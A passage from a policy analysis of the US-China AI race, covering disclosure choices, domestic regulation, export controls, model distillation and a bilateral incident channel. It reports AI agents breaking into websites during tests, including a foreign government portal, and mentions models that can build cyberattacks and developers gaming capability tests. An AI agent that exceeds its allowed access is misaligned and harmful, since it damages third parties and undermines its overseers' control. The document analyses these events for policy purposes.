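One research method halves the compute needed for training. The laboratory should keep the details secret but expect rivals to work them out within months, so it should not plan a long slowdown that depends on the secret. Officials should know that progress is about to speed up, which they can understand without the technical details. The other method detects deception in models without making them more capable, and the laboratory should publish it.

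The model can also break into a widely used type of hospital software. The government and the software's makers should hear about this immediately, and other laboratories should learn that their own models may soon be able to do it. Once the makers have had time to fix the software, the public should learn how dangerous the model is, but not how the attack works.

Finally, one of the laboratory's agents has broken into a foreign website during a test. The laboratory should call the website's owner within a day or so, even if its investigation is unfinished. Rivals in both countries should learn the cause, and Chinese laboratories could hear it through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September.

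| Finding | Publish? | Share with government? | Share with rivals? | Withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the new model | No | Supervised access, no copy | No | Yes |
| Method that halves training compute | No | Its effect, not the details | No | Yes, for the months it lasts |
| Method that detects deception | Yes | Yes | Yes, Chinese laboratories included | No |
| Ability to break into hospital software | The danger, after repairs | Yes, immediately | A warning without details | Only the working attack |
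| Agent's break-in at a foreign website | Yes, once the owner has fixed the flaw | Yes, when the owner is told | The cause, within days | Only the flaw, until the owner has fixed it |

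## Regulating AI companies at home: whether rules hand the lead to China

American AI companies still decide mostly for themselves how long to test a model and when to report a failure, though some states have begun to regulate these decisions. In November 2025, President Trump wrote that China could "easily catch" the United States unless one federal standard replaced the states' separate rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025).

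In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on testing new AI models a few hours before the ceremony, because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, reports that Trump signed a weaker version in June. It created a voluntary programme of government tests 30 days before a model's release, instead of 90.

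His position softened in November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) covered a television interview in which he said he did not mind guardrails. According to a summary by the Iranian news agency Mehr, he added that rules must not leave America second to China, which currently has no such restrictions. Ten days later he spoke in Shenzhen, and news organisations disagree about what he said. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the phrase as "robust regulation". Only the second version would rule out strong American rules as well as international ones.

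### What China regulates

China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, and Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, calls them the most burdensome in the world. The main ones are:

| In force since | Subject | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register important algorithms and let users switch off personal recommendations |
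| January 2023 | Deepfakes | Label them and check users' identities |
| August 2023 | Generative AI for the public | Register models and test them before release |
| September 2025 | AI-generated content | Add visible labels and hidden markers |
| July 2026 | Human-like services, such as AI companions | Protect users from dependence and psychological harm |

The 2023 regulation has affected companies most. A developer must ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from inciting people against the state to age discrimination, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be "correct". The developer must also screen its training data in a similar way. At first, some companies waited several months for permission to release a model. Others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

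The July 2026 rules deal with a different danger. A December 2025 draft would have made companies interrupt users after two hours of continuous conversation and bring in a human if a user threatened suicide.

Trump's claim is therefore wrong about rules in general, but closer to the truth about limits on AI capabilities. The 2023 regulation exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory can train a very capable model and use it for research without registering it. The compulsory questions mainly cover the content a model produces for the public, not whether it can hack a bank or escape its developers' control. A national framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. China regulates AI products heavily but does little to limit how capable its models become,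 and most of the American rules that Trump opposes would not limit capabilities either.

In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that America could regulate AI without losing its lead. They thought Chinese laboratories were far behind, depended on American research and chips, and were hampered by government censorship. They were too confident about the gap, which has since shrunk to months. But the gap shrank while China's own AI rules were in force, which supports their view that a country can regulate AI and still compete.

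Even so, China might have caught up sooner without the rules. Waiting for a regulator also hurts a follower less than a leader, because the follower can spend the time learning from the leader's models. Sheehan thinks that capital, talent and computing power matter far more to China's progress than policy, and that China limited the damage from regulation by writing narrow rules quickly and revising them often. In 2022 its regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms. After years of meeting with companies and reviewing their test results, they now enforce the rules more sensibly.

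### The rules American companies face

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company with these duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for reporting an incident and has fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

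The European Union is stricter. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order companies to withdraw them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. The rules apply to Chinese companies that sell in Europe as well as American ones.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the lightest of these arrangements. AP reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed it with Trump. Internal and external auditors are to assess safety, which includes checking whether AI systems operate as intended, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI as Concerns Mount* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company under pressure could abandon it, much as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

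The administration has opposed even light rules when they were compulsory. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, proposed a bill much like California's law. It would have required companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have protected whistleblowers. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had already directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. NYU Stern's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* points out that the White House wants to block state regulation of frontier development without putting federal regulation in its place.

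Congress may decide otherwise. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and from January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. One sponsor now proposes to let stricter state laws stand. In his November essay, Amodei calls for more, including compulsory audits and restrictions on developing or releasing models that fail safety requirements.

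### What each kind of rule might cost

The figures below are rough assumptions about a large developer. They show which rules could use up much of a four-to-nine-month lead.

| Rule | Cost in money | Delay | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | $10 million a year | None | None |
| Independent audits | $25 million a year | Up to half a month | Up to 6 to 13% |
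| Testing for 30 days before release | $100 million per release | 1 month | 11 to 25% |
| Testing for 90 days before release | $300 million per release | 3 months | 33 to 75% |
| A licence before each large training run | $600 million or more per run | 6 months per run | 67 to 150% |
| Government takeover | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Perhaps 6 to 12 months | 67 to 300% |

Twenty employees who cost $500,000 each could write the safety plans and reports, and 50 could carry out or support the audits. They can do this while engineers build the next model. Testing and licensing cost a company sales by delaying a model's release. If a company has sales of $1 billion a month and its new model would raise them by 10 per cent, each month of delay costs it $100 million.

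A 30-day government test delays a model's release by less than a month if it overlaps with tests the company would do anyway. These delays don't add up from one model to the next, because the company can train a new model while the government tests the last one. Like any release delay, they mostly shorten the lead in released models.

Requiring a licence before training causes much more delay, because work on the next model has to wait. For comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide within ten months on ordinary new medicines and within six on urgent ones. A six-month wait before each of two successive training runs would put American laboratories a year behind their old schedule. China would probably slow down somewhat too, so the American lead would shrink by less than a year, but it might still disappear.

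The effect of a government takeover on the pace of development is the hardest to estimate. It could be expensive, since investors valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion in October 2025. Staff might leave, and those who stayed might wait half a year or more for a top-secret clearance. But a merged project could pool the companies' chips and train a larger model than any of them could afford alone, so a takeover might eventually speed up development.

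### What companies have done under earlier rules

The largest figure in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an industry group, which estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the estimate were right, it would not show that state laws delay the next frontier model.

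Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides better evidence that broad rules can do harm. Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Frontier AI laws would probably do less damage of this kind, because they apply to a few rich companies, while the GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data.

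Rules have also delayed AI products in Europe. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 because of a dispute with the privacy regulator, and Google's Bard reached the European Union nearly four months after its American launch. But Americans could use both products during these delays, and the companies kept developing them. A delay in one market reduces sales there, but it does not necessarily weaken a country's technological lead.

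Threats to leave are weaker evidence. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI law, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that in December 2026 CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. He was more worried about small businesses facing conflicting state rules than about frontier laboratories. California's law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to judge its effect on where companies invest.

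### How rules could help America compete

Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* argues that people who trust AI systems will use them more widely, which would help the United States stay competitive. An Edelman poll in November 2025 found that 87 per cent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in America. China's rules can't explain the whole gap, since trust has many causes and people in an authoritarian state may answer pollsters cautiously. But distrust can slow American companies by limiting the data centres they need to train frontier models. Midterm voters from both parties opposed unlimited construction of data centres, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

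Some conservatives support AI rules on national security grounds. Schweickhardt (2026), of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks neglecting basic security endangers America more than letting the government examine AI systems. Anthropic disclosed in September that foreign actors, some of them in China, had used its Claude models for cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). A law requiring every American developer to watch for such users would deny rivals some of the capability they now get by opening an account.

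Preventing accidents can also save time. A half-month audit would have saved at least as much time as it took if it had prevented either of the pauses in training that followed the break-ins of 2026. But it would have had to cover internal tests, because OpenAI had left its usual monitoring out of them. Current laws have similar gaps. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have required OpenAI to report its agent's break-in at the Australian government portal.

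A scholar of technology and international relations argues in *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (Homeland Security Newswire, September 2026) that American rules would also slow China. The scholar compares America to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it.

How much a slowdown in America would also slow China depends on how much China gains from copying American companies. This argument for regulation supports only rules that slow those companies down. Publishing a safety plan doesn't slow them, so it leaves China as much to copy as before. Advocates of regulation can't claim that a rule holds China back if they also say it doesn't slow America.

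### How heavy rules could backfire

Compliance costs favour large companies. A $25 million audit takes 5 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million a year, but 0.25 per cent at one that earns $10 billion. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found a similar pattern after the GDPR took effect. Websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those services became 17 per cent more concentrated, to Google's benefit. If heavy AI rules drove out small developers, the remaining companies would have less reason to innovate and more influence over the next set of rules.

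Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did, but a threshold based on computing power soon becomes outdated. DeepSeek's V3, the model from late 2024 that alarmed investors, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. Such a law could burden an American laboratory but exempt a more efficient rival with a similar model. Legislators could add a threshold based on tested capabilities, though developers may then train their models to do well or badly on those tests.

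Strict American rules could also lead customers to switch to Chinese models. If a regulator delays an American model or makes it refuse too many requests, anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did during the July attack. A ban on using such models would be hard to enforce once people had copies, although a government could still apply its rules to companies that sell access to them. The risk is greatest for rules that delay or worsen American products, and small for rules that only require developers to disclose what they have tested.

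Bad standards can outlast the problems they were written for. Fiefia opposes a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and a licensing test written today could become outdated just as quickly. Lawmakers sometimes correct themselves. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

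### A model of when regulation does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when rules improve an AI race and when they make it worse. Two teams must complete a number of steps to win a large prize, and they earn smaller sums from the AI market along the way. A safe team works at speed 1 and pays for its precautions. An unsafe team skips the precautions and works at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. If others discover its recklessness at any step, it also earns nothing from the market for that step.

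In the model, a team can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safely and then copy its rival's last move. Teams tend to imitate whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best strategy, so successful behaviour spreads.

In a short race, the final prize matters much more than the market. Suppose the prize is worth 1 per unit of time when both teams are safe, so each expects 1/2. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast but lose everything with probability p, so each expects s(1 − p)/2. Both teams are better off both being safe when p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

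Teams may not choose safety, however, because an unsafe team that faces a safe one wins the whole prize, with an expected payoff of s(1 − p), while the safe team gets nothing. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, safety does better only when 1/2 > 3s(1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s). When p is below this limit but still high enough that both teams would be better off safe, recklessness spreads and regulation helps.

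| Speed of an unsafe team (s) | Regulation does harm | Regulation helps | Teams choose safety anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | Risk below 2% | 2 to 67% | Above 67% |
| 1.1 | Below 9% | 9 to 70% | Above 70% |
| 1.5 | Below 33% | 33 to 78% | Above 78% |
| 2 | Below 50% | 50 to 83% | Above 83% |

If recklessness makes a team 50 per cent faster and the risk is 20 per cent, a rule that forces both teams to be safe makes them worse off, because the speed they lose is worth more than the safety they gain. If recklessness makes a team only 2 per cent faster, regulation helps at almost any serious level of risk. With more than two teams, regulation helps in a wider range of cases, because it is more likely that at least one team will be reckless.

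In a long race, the market matters more than the prize for winning, and teams can be too careful because they fear being caught and provoking their rival into recklessness. In one of the researchers' examples, the market is worth 4 per step, precautions cost 1, and recklessness is discovered 10 per cent of the time. Two safe teams earn 1 each, while two unsafe teams earn 1.98 each if they avoid disaster. Strict rules then do harm whenever the risk of disaster is below about 50 per cent. But precautions in this example cost half of each safe team's revenue. If they cost 2 per cent of revenue, as a safety plan might for a company that earns $500 million a year, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent.

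The model also includes only the competitors' gains and losses. Han and his co-authors tested a version in which the teams share the damage, but it still leaves out harm to people outside the race. Suppose a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to ten times what two safe teams earn together. With s at 1.5, safe development would then be better for society when the risk exceeds about 4 per cent, instead of 33 per cent. If a disaster would kill many people, regulation is justified at much lower risks than the table suggests.

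A further problem is that American law would bind only one side of a race with China. In the model, where neither team starts ahead, a safe team always loses a short race against an unsafe one. A safe team with a lead of L months would still finish first if it had less than L/(s − 1) months of work left, where s is its rival's speed divided by its own. With a seven-month lead, that is 70 months if the rival works 1.1 times as fast, but only 14 months if it works 1.5 times as fast. The United States could therefore adopt rules without waiting for China if they slowed its laboratories only slightly. Licensing that slowed them by a third would be much riskier to keep for more than a year unless China also accepted limits.

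## Restricting China's access to chips and models

American rules slow only American companies, so a government that wants to regulate AI and stay ahead may also try to slow China down. Since 2022, the United States has tried to do this mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. More recently, American companies and officials have also tried to stop Chinese laboratories from learning from American models.

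### Why the controls target computing power

A laboratory needs data, methods and computing power to train a frontier model. People can email data and methods across borders, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects that officials can count and which very few companies can make well. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Almost all of these companies depend on some American technology, and the US government uses this to claim authority over foreign companies' sales.

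The rules of October 2022 restricted chips and the tools for making them. Regulators rate chips by a score now called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The newer H100 scores about 15,800.

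At first a chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia therefore made versions with slower connections for China, the A800 and H800, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model. The Commerce Department closed this gap a year after the first rule took effect.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and for advanced chipmaking tools |
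| October 2023 | A800 and H800 covered; no exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| May 2025 | End of President Biden's plan for worldwide chip licensing; warning against using Huawei's AI chips |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent many chips to Chinese companies |

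President Trump agreed to the H200 sales in December 2025. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, had argued that a ban would only help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. The administration did not go as far as he wanted. It never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips, and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

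### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 chip could still rent one in Malaysia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips after 2023. Many of their data centres sold computing time to China.

The rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. It also applies to chips already installed if the data centre starts giving a Chinese company that much access. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers middlemen who train models for a Chinese company. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

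The limit still allows useful work. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so 750 similar chips could do it in about five months. The result would be comparable to the best Chinese model of late 2024, but a frontier model of 2026 needs far more chip-hours. The rule treats data centres that share work as one, which makes it hard to assemble a large training cluster from small rentals. Running a model for customers from several separate sites would be easier.

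The rule may also face a challenge in court. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no chip or software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed one. The department now says that the 2023 rule already banned them.

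### Evidence that the controls work

The USCC found in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind American ones, and that China also trails in memory, chipmaking tools and software. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, quotes the commission's judgement that the gap in computing power is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls".

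David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's newest chip was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The gap in quantity was even larger. The think tank IFP estimated that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million for the United States. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* attributes the low output to shortages of advanced manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins memory to processor.

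Chinese companies describe the same problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win state support, but Lau also had a reason not to, since he was giving Tencent's investors bad news.

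Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told Congress that Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and much less capital than American ones. Some of the gap in computing power would therefore remain even if Washington dropped every control, so the USCC may slightly overstate the controls' effect when it says "largely".

Even a large gap in chips does not hold back every use of AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026) points out that running an open model takes less computing power than training a frontier model. Chinese factories can run open models on modest hardware and collect industrial data that American companies don't have. Controls on training chips can slow a Chinese attempt at superintelligence, but they do little to stop China from improving its manufacturing.

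### Smuggling and other leaks

IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, but that America produces between 43 and 111 times as much as Huawei. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because American chips go to customers all over the world. Still, the difference suggests that Chinese laboratories do much of their work on American chips that they bought before the bans, bought under licence, rented or smuggled.

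The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. These figures are very uncertain. More recent evidence comes from individual cases. Investigators found banned B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. Reuters counted more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips, and purchase records show military buyers seeking the chips, as the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports. Those records start in 2019, so some of the purchases were legal at the time.

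Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, where the law was unclear.

Export controls have let through chipmaking tools on a larger scale, mostly in legal sales. Chinese chipmakers spent about $38 billion in one year on equipment from the five main American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, or 39 per cent of those companies' combined sales, according to El Balad's *الصين تشتري معدات صناعة الشرائح بـ 38 مليار دولار*, an Egyptian report on a congressional investigation. Because the three countries' rules differ, a Chinese factory could buy from one country what another would not sell. These sales may matter more in the long run than smuggled chips, because a factory can keep producing new chips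 after the smuggled ones wear out or become obsolete.

The November rule may stop more than earlier ones did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no loss of revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If she is right, many of the chips China can no longer rent will go to American laboratories, so the rule would speed up America as well as slow China.

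### What China would have done anyway

China had a motive to build its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, which critics say created that motive. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for replacing foreign chips.

The effort grew after the controls began. A third fund, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), about as much as the first two together. The controls also brought Huawei customers, which subsidies had failed to do. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips and software, but in 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He had an interest in making the loss sound serious, but there is no doubt that Nvidia lost market share.

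The H200 licences partly tested whether selling chips would keep China dependent on America. Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted the imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has roughly 40 per cent of the computing power of a B300, so these chips equal about 240,000 B300s. That is more computing power than IFP expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. In November Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China without explaining why.

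Beijing was therefore willing to leave its AI laboratories short of chips to help its own chipmakers. Perhaps it always wanted independence and would have pursued it under any American policy. It may also have learned from three years of changing rules that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Both explanations are probably true, and under either, relaxing the controls now would not persuade China to give up making its own chips.

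China's limits on raw materials are easier to connect to American decisions. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three have military uses, and gallium and germanium are also used in chips. In October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own, China announced sweeping limits on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, and both governments suspended the new measures for a year.

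But chip controls were only one cause. China had restricted rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010, and it imposed its April 2025 limits in response to Trump's tariffs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes how America and its allies dominate chips while China dominates critical raw materials. Either country can hurt the other, so American officials have to consider retaliation when they tighten a rule. China's commerce ministry also promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule.

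The controls also add to mistrust, though nobody can say by how much. In most formal models of AI races, greater enmity makes both sides take more risks. Chinese officials think the controls are designed to keep their country behind, and American officials such as Feith defend them in almost those terms. Tariffs, Taiwan and spying would keep relations poor even without the controls, but Beijing is less likely to believe an offer of joint restraint while it regards the controls as an attempt to hold back its whole economy.

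### Distillation

A laboratory can distil an American model without its weights or the American chips used to train it. If distillation helps China as much as quadrupling its computing power would, as IFP's 6.5-month estimate implies, stopping it would help America more than a chip rule that halved China's computing power.

The known distillation campaigns have grown. The Chinese company MiniMax, which concentrated on programming, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. By September the figure for Alibaba alone was 151 million, according to ChinaTalk. These counts measure effort more than benefit, because a laboratory can learn more from solutions to a thousand hard problems than from solutions to a million easy ones. Distillers are also hard to distinguish from ordinary customers. Dealers in China resell access to Anthropic's Claude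 through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data.

American laboratories have responded by hiding their models' written reasoning and using software that looks for suspicious patterns of questions. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent. Hiding the reasoning protects a model's skill in mathematics better than its skill in programming. A customer who uses a model to write software has to see the files it edits and the commands it runs, and a Chinese laboratory can copy those steps and check the results with ordinary software tests. Programming is also the most dangerous skill to let others copy, because it is the most useful for automating AI research and breaking into computers.

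The United States tried a blunter measure in June 2026, when it briefly suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. A restriction by nationality affects customers in Japan or Germany as much as those in China. Distillers already use fraudulent accounts and proxies, so it would not stop them unless the company checked every customer's identity. Such checks would make distillation more expensive, and a company could apply them to its heaviest users without excluding whole nationalities.

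In its 2025 Nature paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek denied intentionally training the underlying model on OpenAI's answers, although it said that some of the web pages it collected contained them. This is plausible for DeepSeek's early models, since the internet is full of ChatGPT's writing, but it does not address the later accusations about fraudulent accounts. Chinese companies could also reply that American laboratories trained their models on books and articles without asking the authors, a practice Trump defended when he launched his AI plan. That criticism is fair, but it does not change how much distillation reduces the lead.

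### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees had questioned the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that Chinese models were already widespread in the American economy, that much of those models' progress came from American models, and that Beijing was using low prices to make other countries dependent.

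There is good, though imprecise, evidence that Chinese models are widely used. In August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that this figure excludes companies running a model on their own computers, so it could understate Chinese models' popularity. The figure could also overstate their popularity, because OpenRouter attracts developers looking for cheap models, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese models are appealing largely because of their price, as access to an American model can cost up to 30 times as much. Anysphere built its own programming model on a Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

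The committees compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing can't switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded. It could keep the next version for Chinese companies, and it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. If Beijing withheld new models, a company that relied on them would fall behind slowly and have time to find another supplier.

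The committees warn that Chinese models may pose a security risk by behaving in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Uren calls this warning "handwavy" because the same is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution with American models too.

The evidence about hacking is stronger. An American developer reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The committees conclude that China is no longer "safely six months behind" in cyber security, but a five-month gap hardly differs from a six-month one. The greater problem is that criminals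 can now use a capability that Anthropic had kept from them.

The committees' best recommendation, as Uren also argues, is to support competitive American open-weight models, because companies will keep choosing Chinese ones until they have a good alternative. But criminals could obtain an American open-weight model with the same hacking skills just as easily, so a subsidy for open models should depend on the same safety tests as a closed release.

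### Whether the extra months make anyone safer

The controls probably account for a large part of the American lead. Without them, Chinese laboratories would still have less money than American ones, but they might have a quarter of the computing power instead of a sixteenth. By IFP's conversion, this would reduce the lead from computing power alone from 13 months to 6.5, and distillation could cancel much of what remained. The figure of a quarter is a guess, but it would have to be far off for the controls to be unimportant.

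These months of advantage over China do not by themselves delay dangerous AI, however, because the leader decides when it is first built. If American laboratories keep working at full speed, or speed up because they receive the chips China was going to rent, they will reach superintelligence no later than they would have without the controls, and researchers will have no more time to learn how to control it. The controls reduce the risk of losing control of AI only if American laboratories are willing to slow down.

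The controls do give some protection against misuse, even if nobody slows down. Chinese laboratories publish models that criminals can use, so delaying those models gives hospitals and banks more time to repair their systems. The extra time helps them only if American developers warn them what the next models will be able to do and give them access to those models for defence.

The months of lead that the controls helped to create may also be hard to save for later. Huawei will eventually make better chips, and the Chinese factories that bought foreign tools will expand. A government that intends to use the lead for safety should therefore start while the controls still work. For example, it could require 90 days of government testing, or require laboratories to secure their weights before they train a stronger model. The White House has so far settled for 30 days of voluntary testing. Either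 requirement would use up at most a few months of the lead and give Americans something in return for the lost sales and Chinese retaliation. If Washington has no such plan, it should not present the controls as a safety policy, though they may still be worth having for military or commercial reasons.

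## Agreeing limits with China: what is possible and how it could be checked

The United States can restrict chip sales without asking China, but it needs China's agreement for both countries to slow down, or even to warn each other of accidents. In 2026 the two governments began to talk about the dangers of AI, but they have not agreed on any limit on how capable their models may become.

### What the two governments have agreed

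During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House text does not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

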